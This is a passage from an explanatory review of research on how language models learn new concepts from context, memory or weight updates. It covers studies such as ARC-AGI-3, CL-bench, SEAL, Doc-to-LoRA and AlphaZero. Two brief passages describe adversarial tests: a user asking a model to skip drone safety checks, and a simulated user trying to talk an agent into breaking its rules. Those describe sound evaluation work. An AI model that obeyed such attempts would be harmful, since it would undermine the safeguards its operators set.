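*In-Context Learning of Representations* examines a model's internal representations as it learns from a prompt. Park and colleagues placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then wrote prompts in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours on the grid, but never mentioned the grid itself. They gave these prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose weights are public.

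As the prompt got longer, the model became better at naming a word that could come next, and its activations for the 16 words changed. Early in the prompt, the words' ordinary meanings determined which activations were similar. Later, when the researchers plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation, the words formed the grid. The researchers tracked the change with a quantity they compared to energy,

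$$E = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. It is small when neighbouring words have similar activations, and it fell as accuracy rose.

Words sometimes kept their old meanings. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual Monday-to-Sunday circle remained the most prominent pattern, and the scrambled order appeared in less prominent directions.

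So a model's concepts can change in some respects while its weights stay fixed, since the model came to treat "apple" as close to words that had nothing to do with fruit. But simple copying may explain this. Attention often copies information from the previous word into the current one. In these prompts the previous word is always a neighbour, so copying alone would make the model's representations of neighbours more similar, and could produce the map without the model ever using it as a map. The result would be more convincing if the model could also answer questions that the prompt never illustrated, such as the shortest route from "apple" to "bird".

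### One grammar book

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, from material much closer to a textbook. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, and almost no text in it is online. The researchers gave the models a grammar of several hundred pages by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences.

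For a human baseline, Tanzer learned the language from the same materials. His translations scored 51.6 out of 100 into English and 57.0 into Kalamang, based on their overlap with a reference translation. The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 and 45.8. A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

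Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. A small translation program trained on those sentences did about as well. This suggests that the model was mostly not applying grammar it had studied, as it had seemed to be. Grammatical information did help with grammatical tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

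These results are for models from 2024, and examples may be more useful than rules for translation in particular. Even so, they suggest caution in interpreting any test of this kind, because a model that answers correctly with a textbook in its context window may have used only the worked examples. Kalamang is also only partly new to these models, since it has nouns, verbs and suffixes, which a model trained on hundreds of languages has already learned.

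### Invented laws and product manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 bodies of unfamiliar material, called contexts. Experts invented some of the material, such as a fictional country's legal system and its precedents. They also altered real material and chose very obscure or recent documents. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, about the length of a long book chapter, and the longest have 65,000. Each context has a few tasks, for a total of 1,899. A model that attempted the tasks without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of them, so it knew almost none of the answers beforehand.

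When given the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Dou and colleagues call context learning in these models "remarkably poor".

The grading was strict, however. A task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a quarter of such tasks, since $0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25$. In one task, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material by drone and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command, but failed because its alternative left out a required airspace request and the drone's number. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers had formatting errors. Many of these failures could result from careless reading as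 easily as from an inability to learn.

Most of the benchmark also concerns stated knowledge. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements behind the criteria to their sources and found that 71.6% were stated explicitly in the material, while only 2.0% were implicit in examples.

One of the four categories does require more. Its tasks provide experimental data, observations or a simulated environment, and the model has to work out the pattern or operate inside the simulation. The average score in this category was only 11.8%, and Dou and colleagues conclude that finding laws is harder for models than applying them. However, GPT-5.1 scored higher on the tasks with experimental data (31.1%) than it did overall, though much lower on those with observational data (16.8%). One dataset also comes from electrons spiralling in a magnetic field, and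 the model's training data covers that physics many times, even though the numbers themselves are new to it.

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 gained little or nothing in several areas. This gives some support to Byrnes over critics who think a model could learn a new subject by reasoning. But these models date from late 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The main results also compare the models only with each other, not with people given the same documents.

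### Games with unstated rules

The best-known test of finding unstated rules is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the first two versions as static puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the transformation that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, released a third version made up of small games.

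In ARC-AGI-3, an agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to act, watch what changes and work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. Later levels add new elements or combine old ones, so the agent has to carry over what it has learned.

The score described in *VISTA* (2026) compares how many actions an agent takes on each level with how many people took on their first try. An agent that matches them earns 100% for the level, and one that takes more actions earns less. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. People can solve all of the games.

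When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified model scored 0.51%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the December scores.

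| Model | Keeps only its chosen notes | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.78% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in the harness, the program that runs the model and manages its memory. In the standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it gets too long. Neither harness changes the model's weights.

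Memory therefore explains much of the difference, and long reasoning at each move seems to matter less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the Bayesian account, the prediction depends on all the examples so far, so a model that discards its observations has less evidence. Notes can make up for some of the loss. The standard harness is a bit like Byrnes's relay of workers who leave notes for each other. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% is a good result under that setup, though the games involve much less to learn than linear algebra does.

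The early scores also seem to have understated how well models could find rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. In this version, people no longer finished in fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the model's trouble with the original games was probably in making sense of the grid.

Zeng and colleagues improved the scores with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, although the harness was allowed a second attempt at games that had gone badly. The model could evidently find the rules once it was told to work this way. GPT-6 Astra did some of this without being told. ARC Prize observed it writing the games' mechanics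 as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

Agents in these games form concepts that nobody has told them, and current models do it at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time. But the concepts are simple. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, notes that the games rely on basic ideas about objects and space, and calls for tests that challenge these assumptions. A model that already understands keys, walls and counters starts with a reasonable prior for most of the rules. The designers chose games that untrained people could solve, so the games can't include a concept like the germ, which took medicine generations to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, aimed at what it calls the "invention gap".

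### Depth

Byrnes's textbook of an unknown science combines several difficulties that these experiments mostly test one at a time. The Kalamang grammar is long enough, but most of its concepts are familiar to anyone who has studied another language. CL-bench has invented rules, but they usually concern courts, software or other subjects covered in the model's training. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the rules, but there are few of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game with six levels.

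These experiments lack the depth of a linear algebra textbook, where new concepts rest on other new concepts, so their results don't contradict Byrnes's view that a model with fixed weights would fail at that depth. They do count against the broader claim that fixed weights prevent a model from building on anything it has just learned, because the later levels of a game require the model to do so.

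Researchers could measure depth with invented mathematics. They would write a chain of twenty definitions, each relying on the one before, and test a model on questions about each definition, with no worked examples to copy. If Byrnes is right, scores should collapse after a few definitions, however clear the explanations are and however long the model reasons. If his critics are right, scores should decline slowly, and more reasoning should help. The researchers would also have to give people the same chain and enough time to study it, since a definition that nobody understands may just be badly written.

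A model that reached the twentieth definition would still lose all of them when its context window emptied, unless they were saved somewhere. They could be saved in a prompt, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that methods that rewrite a small model's prompt did worse on later tasks, although they picked up new material quickly.

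## Experiments on storing new concepts in memory or weights

An agent can carry a concept from one task to the next either in external memory or in its model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on professional work, covers both with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights, $s_n$ for what the agent has stored outside them, $e_n$ for its latest experience and $U_n$ for the procedure for learning from that experience. If the weights stay fixed ($\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$), everything the agent learns has to go into $s$.

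A note about germs has no effect until the agent finds and reads it, whereas a change to the weights affects every later task, including those unrelated to germs. Changing the weights can also damage the model's existing knowledge. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on new material could erase what it had learned earlier, a problem usually called catastrophic forgetting.

### Measuring what a learner keeps

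Suppose a model takes $T$ lessons in a row, and let $a_{t,i}$ be its score on questions about lesson $i$ after it has finished lesson $t$. Its average accuracy after lesson $t$, and its forgetting by the end of the course, are

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i \le j < T} a_{j,i} - a_{T,i}\Big)$$

Forgetting is measured by comparing the model's best score on each earlier lesson with its final score on that lesson. The last lesson doesn't count, because the model has had no chance to forget it.

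For example, imagine a model that takes lessons on germs, genes and vitamins, with these results:

| | Germ questions | Gene questions | Vitamin questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the germ lesson | 90% | | |
| After the gene lesson | 90% | 80% | |
| After the vitamin lesson | 40% | 80% | 90% |

The vitamin lesson has made the model worse at the germ lesson. Perhaps it now answers that a poor diet causes childbed fever. Average accuracy goes from 90% to 85% to 70%, and forgetting is $\frac{1}{2}[(90-40)+(80-80)] = 25$ percentage points. A model that learned all three subjects to 70% and forgot nothing would have the same final average, so we need both numbers to describe the result.

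*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adds a measure called forward transfer, which is the model's score on a lesson just before that lesson begins, minus its score on the same lesson before the first lesson. This is arguably the best of these measures for concepts, since a model that understands germs should be able to answer some questions about vaccines before anyone teaches it about vaccines.

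### Concept-1K

In *Can LLMs Learn New Concepts Incrementally without Forgetting?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2024) taught language models 1,023 concepts in sequence. They asked GPT-4 for 600 concepts in each of six fields, such as the environment and the economy, and hand-picked those that seemed recent and specific. GPT-4 then wrote a set of facts about each concept and turned each fact into two questions with the same short answer. For example, one fact was that groundwater recharge requires permeable surfaces. The model trained on one question about this fact and had to answer the other, a rewording of the first.

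The concepts came in ten lessons of about a hundred each. Llama 2 7B, an open model, learned each lesson perfectly but forgot much of it as later lessons arrived. Over the whole course, it averaged 74.7% accuracy on the questions it had trained on, with 37 points of forgetting, and 30.6% on reworded questions, with 21 points of forgetting. LoRA, a less resource-intensive training method that adds a small correction to the original weights without changing them, did worse, with 41.8% accuracy on the trained questions and 81 points of forgetting.

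The most effective remedy was replay, which mixes examples from old lessons into each new one. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a much smaller model, Pythia-410M. With every old example in the mix, average accuracy on the trained questions rose from 58% to 99% and forgetting nearly vanished, but training took 110 minutes instead of 27. Accuracy on the reworded questions rose only from 17.7% to 25.7%, so the model still couldn't give most of the answers it had retained when the wording changed. Another method showed hardly any forgetting because it had learned almost nothing.

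Despite its name, Concept-1K is mostly a test of short facts, many of which are not new. Zheng and colleagues wanted concepts that emerged after January 2022, but their list includes sea level rise, orbital mechanics and letters of credit, which banks have issued for centuries. Models scored close to zero before any teaching, which the researchers take as a sign that the concepts are new. But GPT-4 also scored close to zero, even though it had written the questions and answers. A more likely explanation for the low scores is that the scoring accepts only exact matches. A model that named melting ice as the cause of sea level rise would get no credit, because the expected answer is "global warming".

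Zheng and colleagues also concluded that in-context learning is a poor substitute for training. GPT-4 scored 21.8% after reading five examples about the same concept, and 86.2% when the examples covered the fact being tested. This seems to show only that one fact about groundwater doesn't reveal another. It would have been fairer to put a page about groundwater recharge in the prompt.

The forgetting was real, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer work showing that some of it can be avoided or reversed. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on new bodies of text with almost no forgetting, by raising the learning rate again at the start and replaying a small amount of the old text. Some of the measured forgetting also turned out to be recoverable, because the model had become worse at the task but still had the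 underlying knowledge. A model also forgets less when it trains on answers it produced itself than when it trains on text from elsewhere, because the outside text changes its behaviour more.

### Turning a document into a change of weights

Concept-1K needed a set of questions for every concept. Newer methods start from an ordinary document, and most of them use LoRA to keep the change small. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

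$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale, $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ has the same small number of rows. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, $W$ contains 16 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ with eight rows and columns contain 64,000 between them. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which people call an adapter. The agent can save an adapter, load it or throw it away.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. SEAL gives the model a passage and asks it to list several implications. It then trains an adapter on the list and asks the model questions about the passage without showing it again. During a preparatory stage, the model writes five lists for each passage, and SEAL tries all five and rewards the one that led to the best answers. This makes the model better at writing material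 it can learn from.

The passages came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without having read the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, but training on the passage plus implications the model had written from it gave 39.7%, or 47.0% after the preparatory stage. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. Rewriting the material apparently helps more than repeating it, which fits the low scores on reworded questions in Concept-1K.

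When the model learned 200 passages at once, SEAL scored 43.8%, against 41.0% for implications from a model that had skipped the preparatory stage, so most of that stage's advantage had gone. When it learned passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. Zweiger and colleagues had not built in any protection against forgetting. The preparatory stage is also slow. Trying out one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds of 50 passages with five lists each would take four to six hours if run one at a time. Someone also has to supply questions with known answers for each passage in that stage.

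Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, removed the need to train on each document. They start from a method called context distillation, in which a model with a document in its context window teaches a copy of itself that can't see the document. For a document $c$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$, training looks for new weights $\theta_c$ that minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

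where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If it reached zero for every question, the copy would answer exactly as if the document were in front of it. But this takes many questions and many training steps per document. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 309 million parameters, to read any document and output a suitable adapter straight away.

On SQuAD, a small Gemma model with one of these adapters reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Making the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation took over 100 seconds and did worse. On longer documents that require combining several facts, the adapter took 0.2 seconds to make and reached 86% of the score with the document in the prompt. Ordinary distillation reached 75% after nearly eight minutes and used five times as much memory. Charakorn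 and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would overtake their method if given hundreds or thousands more practice questions, but would take much longer. Their method requires most of its computation up front, since the second network had to learn from millions of examples. The adapted model may also treat every question as if it were about the stored document.

Researchers have since used this approach to store code repositories and agents' skills, according to *vSFT* (2026), which uses it to update an agent's weights from a supervisor's spoken-style corrections. The generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) outperforms earlier ones but still does worse than a model that can read the document. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With the adapter and no document in view, the model predicted the document's next token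 correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This test measures how well the model can recite a text, and the system has not yet been tested on practical tasks.

Context distillation is also limited because the teacher is the same model with the document in its prompt. If Byrnes is right that a model can't understand a textbook of an unknown science by reading it, distillation would copy that lack of understanding into the weights.

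### Learning a new subject without losing the old one

Context distillation is a form of self-distillation, in which one version of a model learns from another. Self-distillation can also protect old knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a variant in which the teacher is the model as it was before training on the current material. The student has to learn the new material while keeping its predictions close to the teacher's. This also requires storing the earlier version and running it alongside the student.

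The comparison covered eight methods, all on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model learned from 500 examples of software tool use, then 500 in finance, then 500 in biology. Self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, improved accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

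The ranking changed when the task was to correct outdated beliefs. The researchers took four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, taught the model 500 changed facts at each step, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A reinforcement-learning method made a smaller average gain, 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, without a similar drop on unchanged facts. All of these scores are low, so the results are stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that any one method is best.

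A new concept often requires both kinds of learning at once. A doctor who accepted germ theory had to keep most of their medical knowledge but give up the belief that bad air caused childbed fever. A method that keeps a model close to its old predictions could make such beliefs harder to remove.

### Learning through notes

External memory avoids damage to the weights, and it can work well with a strong model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested it on customer service for a simulated bank. The agent has to find the bank's policies in about 700 documents, and a program checks whether it left the customer's account in the right state. After each conversation, the agent writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and saves it in a memory system called Spark, which it can search in later conversations. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes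 Spark.

The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. When the only feedback was whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large solved 1.6 times as many tasks as it did without memory. When it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it solved 2.6 times as many, including 22 of the 84 it had never solved without memory. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also improved when using the other's notes, Mistral Large by 22 percentage points and Sonnet by 7.

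These gains are useful for a company whose customers keep having the same problems. But the agent repeated the same 97 tasks after corrections had shown it what to do. The experiment tests whether an agent can write down a solution, find it and follow it, which is very different from applying an idea in a new situation.

Notes can also interfere with each other. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired several families of faulty programs and saved short instructions as it went. With one shared memory it averaged 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never learned anything, because instructions that helped with one family misled the agent in others. When the agent saw each instruction only in the family it came from, the average rose to 0.816. In a broader experiment with 27 task sequences, shared memory was only slightly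 worse than none. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) applies the standard measure of forgetting, normally used for weights, to stored notes.

Still, agents usually do better with some memory than with none. *SCLATE* (2026) found this for every memory set-up it tried across ten models. But adding a specialized memory system to an agent that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. *AGENTCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, suggests that good memory systems are hard to tell from bad ones partly because many benchmarks don't ensure that earlier tasks contain anything useful for later ones. When Shu and colleagues built sequences in which later tasks reused earlier partial solutions, differences between memory systems became clearer. In ordinary sequences, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse.

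### Notes against weights

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) strongly favored changing the weights. The agent, again Qwen3-8B, had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model played a user who tried to talk it into breaking them. The simulated user adapted as the agent improved. The agent went through 100 scenarios in five batches, and either kept examples from earlier scenarios in its prompt or learned from them through an adapter. In the table, "unseen scenarios" are those in batches the agent had not yet reached.

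| Method | Unseen scenarios | Forgetting | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | | 27.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Self-distillation from feedback | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Some of the self-distillation method's lead may come from better information, because it could learn from feedback in words while the two reinforcement-learning methods had only a score. With REINFORCE++, replay improved results when the system could reuse a record for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50 because the model had changed too much since it produced the records. The set-up needed two high-end graphics processors for a small model, one to run the agent and one to train it.

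Differences in the tasks explain a good part of the apparent contradiction between Fallah and colleagues and Tablan and colleagues. Bank customers with the same problem need the same solution, so a note about it stays useful, but an attacker who adapts will try something that isn't in the notes. The kind of memory also differed, since one agent searched through short rules and the other had old examples in its prompt. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 are also much more capable than Qwen3-8B, so they may be better at using what they read.

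*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is better evidence that the task itself matters, because most of its tests hold the model and the computing budget constant. In one test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, a task with a weak and noisy signal. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, while prompt rewriting and the reinforcement-learning method that had done well on changed facts both got worse. In a test with chains of actions in an email app, notes and training both helped. Notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and training on a stronger agent's records raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40%.

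Both studies that compare notes with weight changes used small models for the weight changes. It is unclear whether changing the weights would still work better on a frontier model, which can make better use of its notes.

### Facts, procedures and concepts

Most of these experiments do not test concepts in the sense of the germ example. SEAL and Doc-to-LoRA store facts from a passage. The bank's rules and the program repairs are procedures, and the agent in *CLaaS* practises following instructions consistently. *Continual Learning Exam* lists five kinds of knowledge that its tasks require: skills with tools, information from earlier assignments, strategies, users' preferences and the conventions of a profession. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, had fixed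 weights, saved notes and a second try after feedback. It passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores reflect both learning and existing ability, since an agent that can't do the first assignment never gets to use what it learned from it.

Which kind of memory looks best depends partly on whether it has to store procedures or concepts. In the format used at the simulated bank, Semmelweis's discovery would become "when you have touched a corpse, wash your hands in chlorinated lime". That note would save many lives, but it wouldn't prevent infection from a shared towel or from a midwife who had never been near a corpse. Cheng and colleagues' remedy for interference, keeping each note within its own family of tasks, would not suit germ theory, which was useful well beyond the maternity ward. An agent that had filed its note on germs under "maternity"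 would not find it when asked about a contaminated well.

In principle, weights are better suited to this than memory, because the model doesn't have to know what to search for. But the low scores on reworded questions in Concept-1K suggest that a concept stored in weights may be just as hard to recall when it comes up in an unexpected way.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* comes closer to testing this. It measures whether a system can combine new information with what it already knew and recall a relevant fact when the question only hints at it. The material is news events, software changes and users' personal histories. Methods that search stored text and methods that train the weights both failed in systematic ways. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) has agents run a series of machine-learning research projects and examines whether earlier projects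 change how the agents explore later ones.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) comes closest to testing concept formation. Its tasks come from six fields, including disease forecasting, signal processing and strategy games. The tasks within a field share a structure that the agent isn't told about, such as how an outbreak spreads or how an opponent plays. An agent that works out the structure and remembers it should improve from task to task, and the benchmark measures that gain separately from the agent's initial ability. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and their memory ranged from the full history to a notepad they edited themselves. *Continual Learning Bench* found that agents could store what they noticed, but they often overgeneralized from recent observations and had trouble telling a lasting pattern from a coincidence in the last few tasks.

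## Training experiments with data that agents make themselves

Agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often mistook coincidences for lasting patterns. An agent that does this would make itself worse by training on everything it concluded. Most experiments with self-generated data therefore use an outside check to test an agent's output before the agent trains on it. The agent proposes many answers to a problem, and the answers that pass the check become training data. The newly trained agent then repeats the process. People have to supply the check, which they can do without knowing the answers.

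If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 2% of its tries finds a solution in about 87% of batches of 100 tries, because $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. If its success rate is zero, every batch fails, however large, and the model gets nothing to train on.

Even so, the loop can teach a model to solve problems that were practically out of reach, without anyone showing it a solution, because practice on easier problems can improve its chances on harder ones. Suppose a hard problem takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 2% of the time. It will get all five right about three times in a billion tries. If it first practises on easier problems until each step succeeds half the time, its chance on the hard problem rises to 3%, and a batch of 100 tries has a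 96% chance of containing a solution. This requires that each step had some chance of success at the start, and that someone or something supplies the easier problems.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest example of a system that went beyond human knowledge by training on data it made itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but no human games to copy (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

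AlphaZero's network reads a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. Before each move, the program looks ahead through many possible continuations, mostly those the network favours. The number of times it explores each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules give a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

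$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference trains the network to forecast more accurately. The middle term trains it to pick, without looking ahead, the moves that the search picked by looking ahead, and the last term keeps the weights small. The next search uses a better network, so it finds better moves for the network to learn from.

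In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any person, after four hours of training on games it played against itself, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate them. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also found the 12 most popular human openings by itself. Researchers have since tried to teach people some of the other ideas it found.

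A game is ideal for such a loop because its rules settle every result immediately and with almost no computation. Winning is also the only goal, so a player can't pass the check without achieving it. And because the opponent is always exactly as strong as the player, the games never become too easy or too hard. But the knowledge doesn't transfer from one game to another. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

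### Naming a pattern and reusing it

AlphaZero's concepts, if it has any, are spread through its weights. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built DreamCoder, a system that writes its concepts down. It solves small programming tasks, most of them given as a few inputs with the correct outputs, and checks each solution by running it. Between rounds, it looks for patterns that recur in its solutions and adds them to a library as new operations.

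Suppose one task is to double every number in a list and another is to subtract one from every number. With only basic operations, the program for doubling is: if the list is empty, return an empty list; otherwise, double the first number and put it in front of the result of doing the same to the rest. The program for subtracting is identical except for one operation. DreamCoder can move everything the two programs share into a new operation, which programmers call "map":

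$$\text{map}(f, x) = \begin{cases} \text{empty list} & \text{if } x \text{ is empty} \\ f(\text{first of } x), \text{ then } \text{map}(f, \text{rest of } x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The solutions shrink to map(double, x) and map(subtract one, x). If a later task is to square every number, map(square, x) is enough.

Shorter programs are also much easier to find. If the long version takes 12 symbols and there are 20 symbols to choose from, a blind search has $20^{12}$ candidates, or about four million billion. With "map" as a 21st symbol, there are only $21^3 = 9{,}261$ programs of three symbols. A larger library gives the search more to choose from at each step, so DreamCoder adds an operation only if that reduces

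$$\text{length of the library} + \sum_{\text{tasks}} \text{length of the solution written with that library}$$

A pattern that occurs only once isn't worth a name.

DreamCoder can build new operations from earlier ones. On list problems, it learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, then its $n$th largest, and finally to sort it. The sorting program used five calls to the library. The same program written in the original operations needed 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would have taken more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

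DreamCoder also worked on numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It started with arithmetic and list operations, and learned 93% of the laws and identities. Along the way, it built vector algebra and a general inverse-square pattern that covers both gravity and the force between electric charges. This pattern comes close to a concept in the germ sense, because it unites cases that looked separate. But people had chosen the laws and sorted the data by law, which was a large part of the original discovery.

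Language models have been less successful at building libraries of functions that they then reuse. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems designed to build reusable libraries for mathematics and found that they almost never reused a stored function. Most of the systems' gains seemed to come from correcting their own errors and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a follow-up study of one of the systems, also found little reuse.

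A newer system, *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), applies DreamCoder's method to proofs in Lean. Its language model groups intermediate results from its proofs, suggests and proves a general lemma for each group, and drops lemmas it seldom uses. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, DreamProver solved 27 of 43 combinatorics problems, compared with 17 for an earlier system using the same model. Across the benchmarks, its proofs were about half as long. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the lemmas are typically well-known theorems. They were probably in the model's training data, so the library of lemmas may have helped it recall useful concepts more than it supplied new ones.

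### Models that set their own problems

A game keeps producing new positions to train on, but a language model needs a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own. It proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. One of the three is then hidden, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Python checks the answer.

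The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction $\bar{r}$ of its tries, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in two of eight tries earns a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. Problems that it always or never solves earn nothing. The reward thus favors problems that are hard but solvable for the model, which roughly serves the same purpose as AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent.

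The model received only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model, from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The best comparable model, which had trained on problems made by people, averaged 48.6 across the coding and mathematics tests.

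"Zero data" describes only this last stage, since the model had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code. What it had learned from that material affected how much it improved. A 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-made problems.

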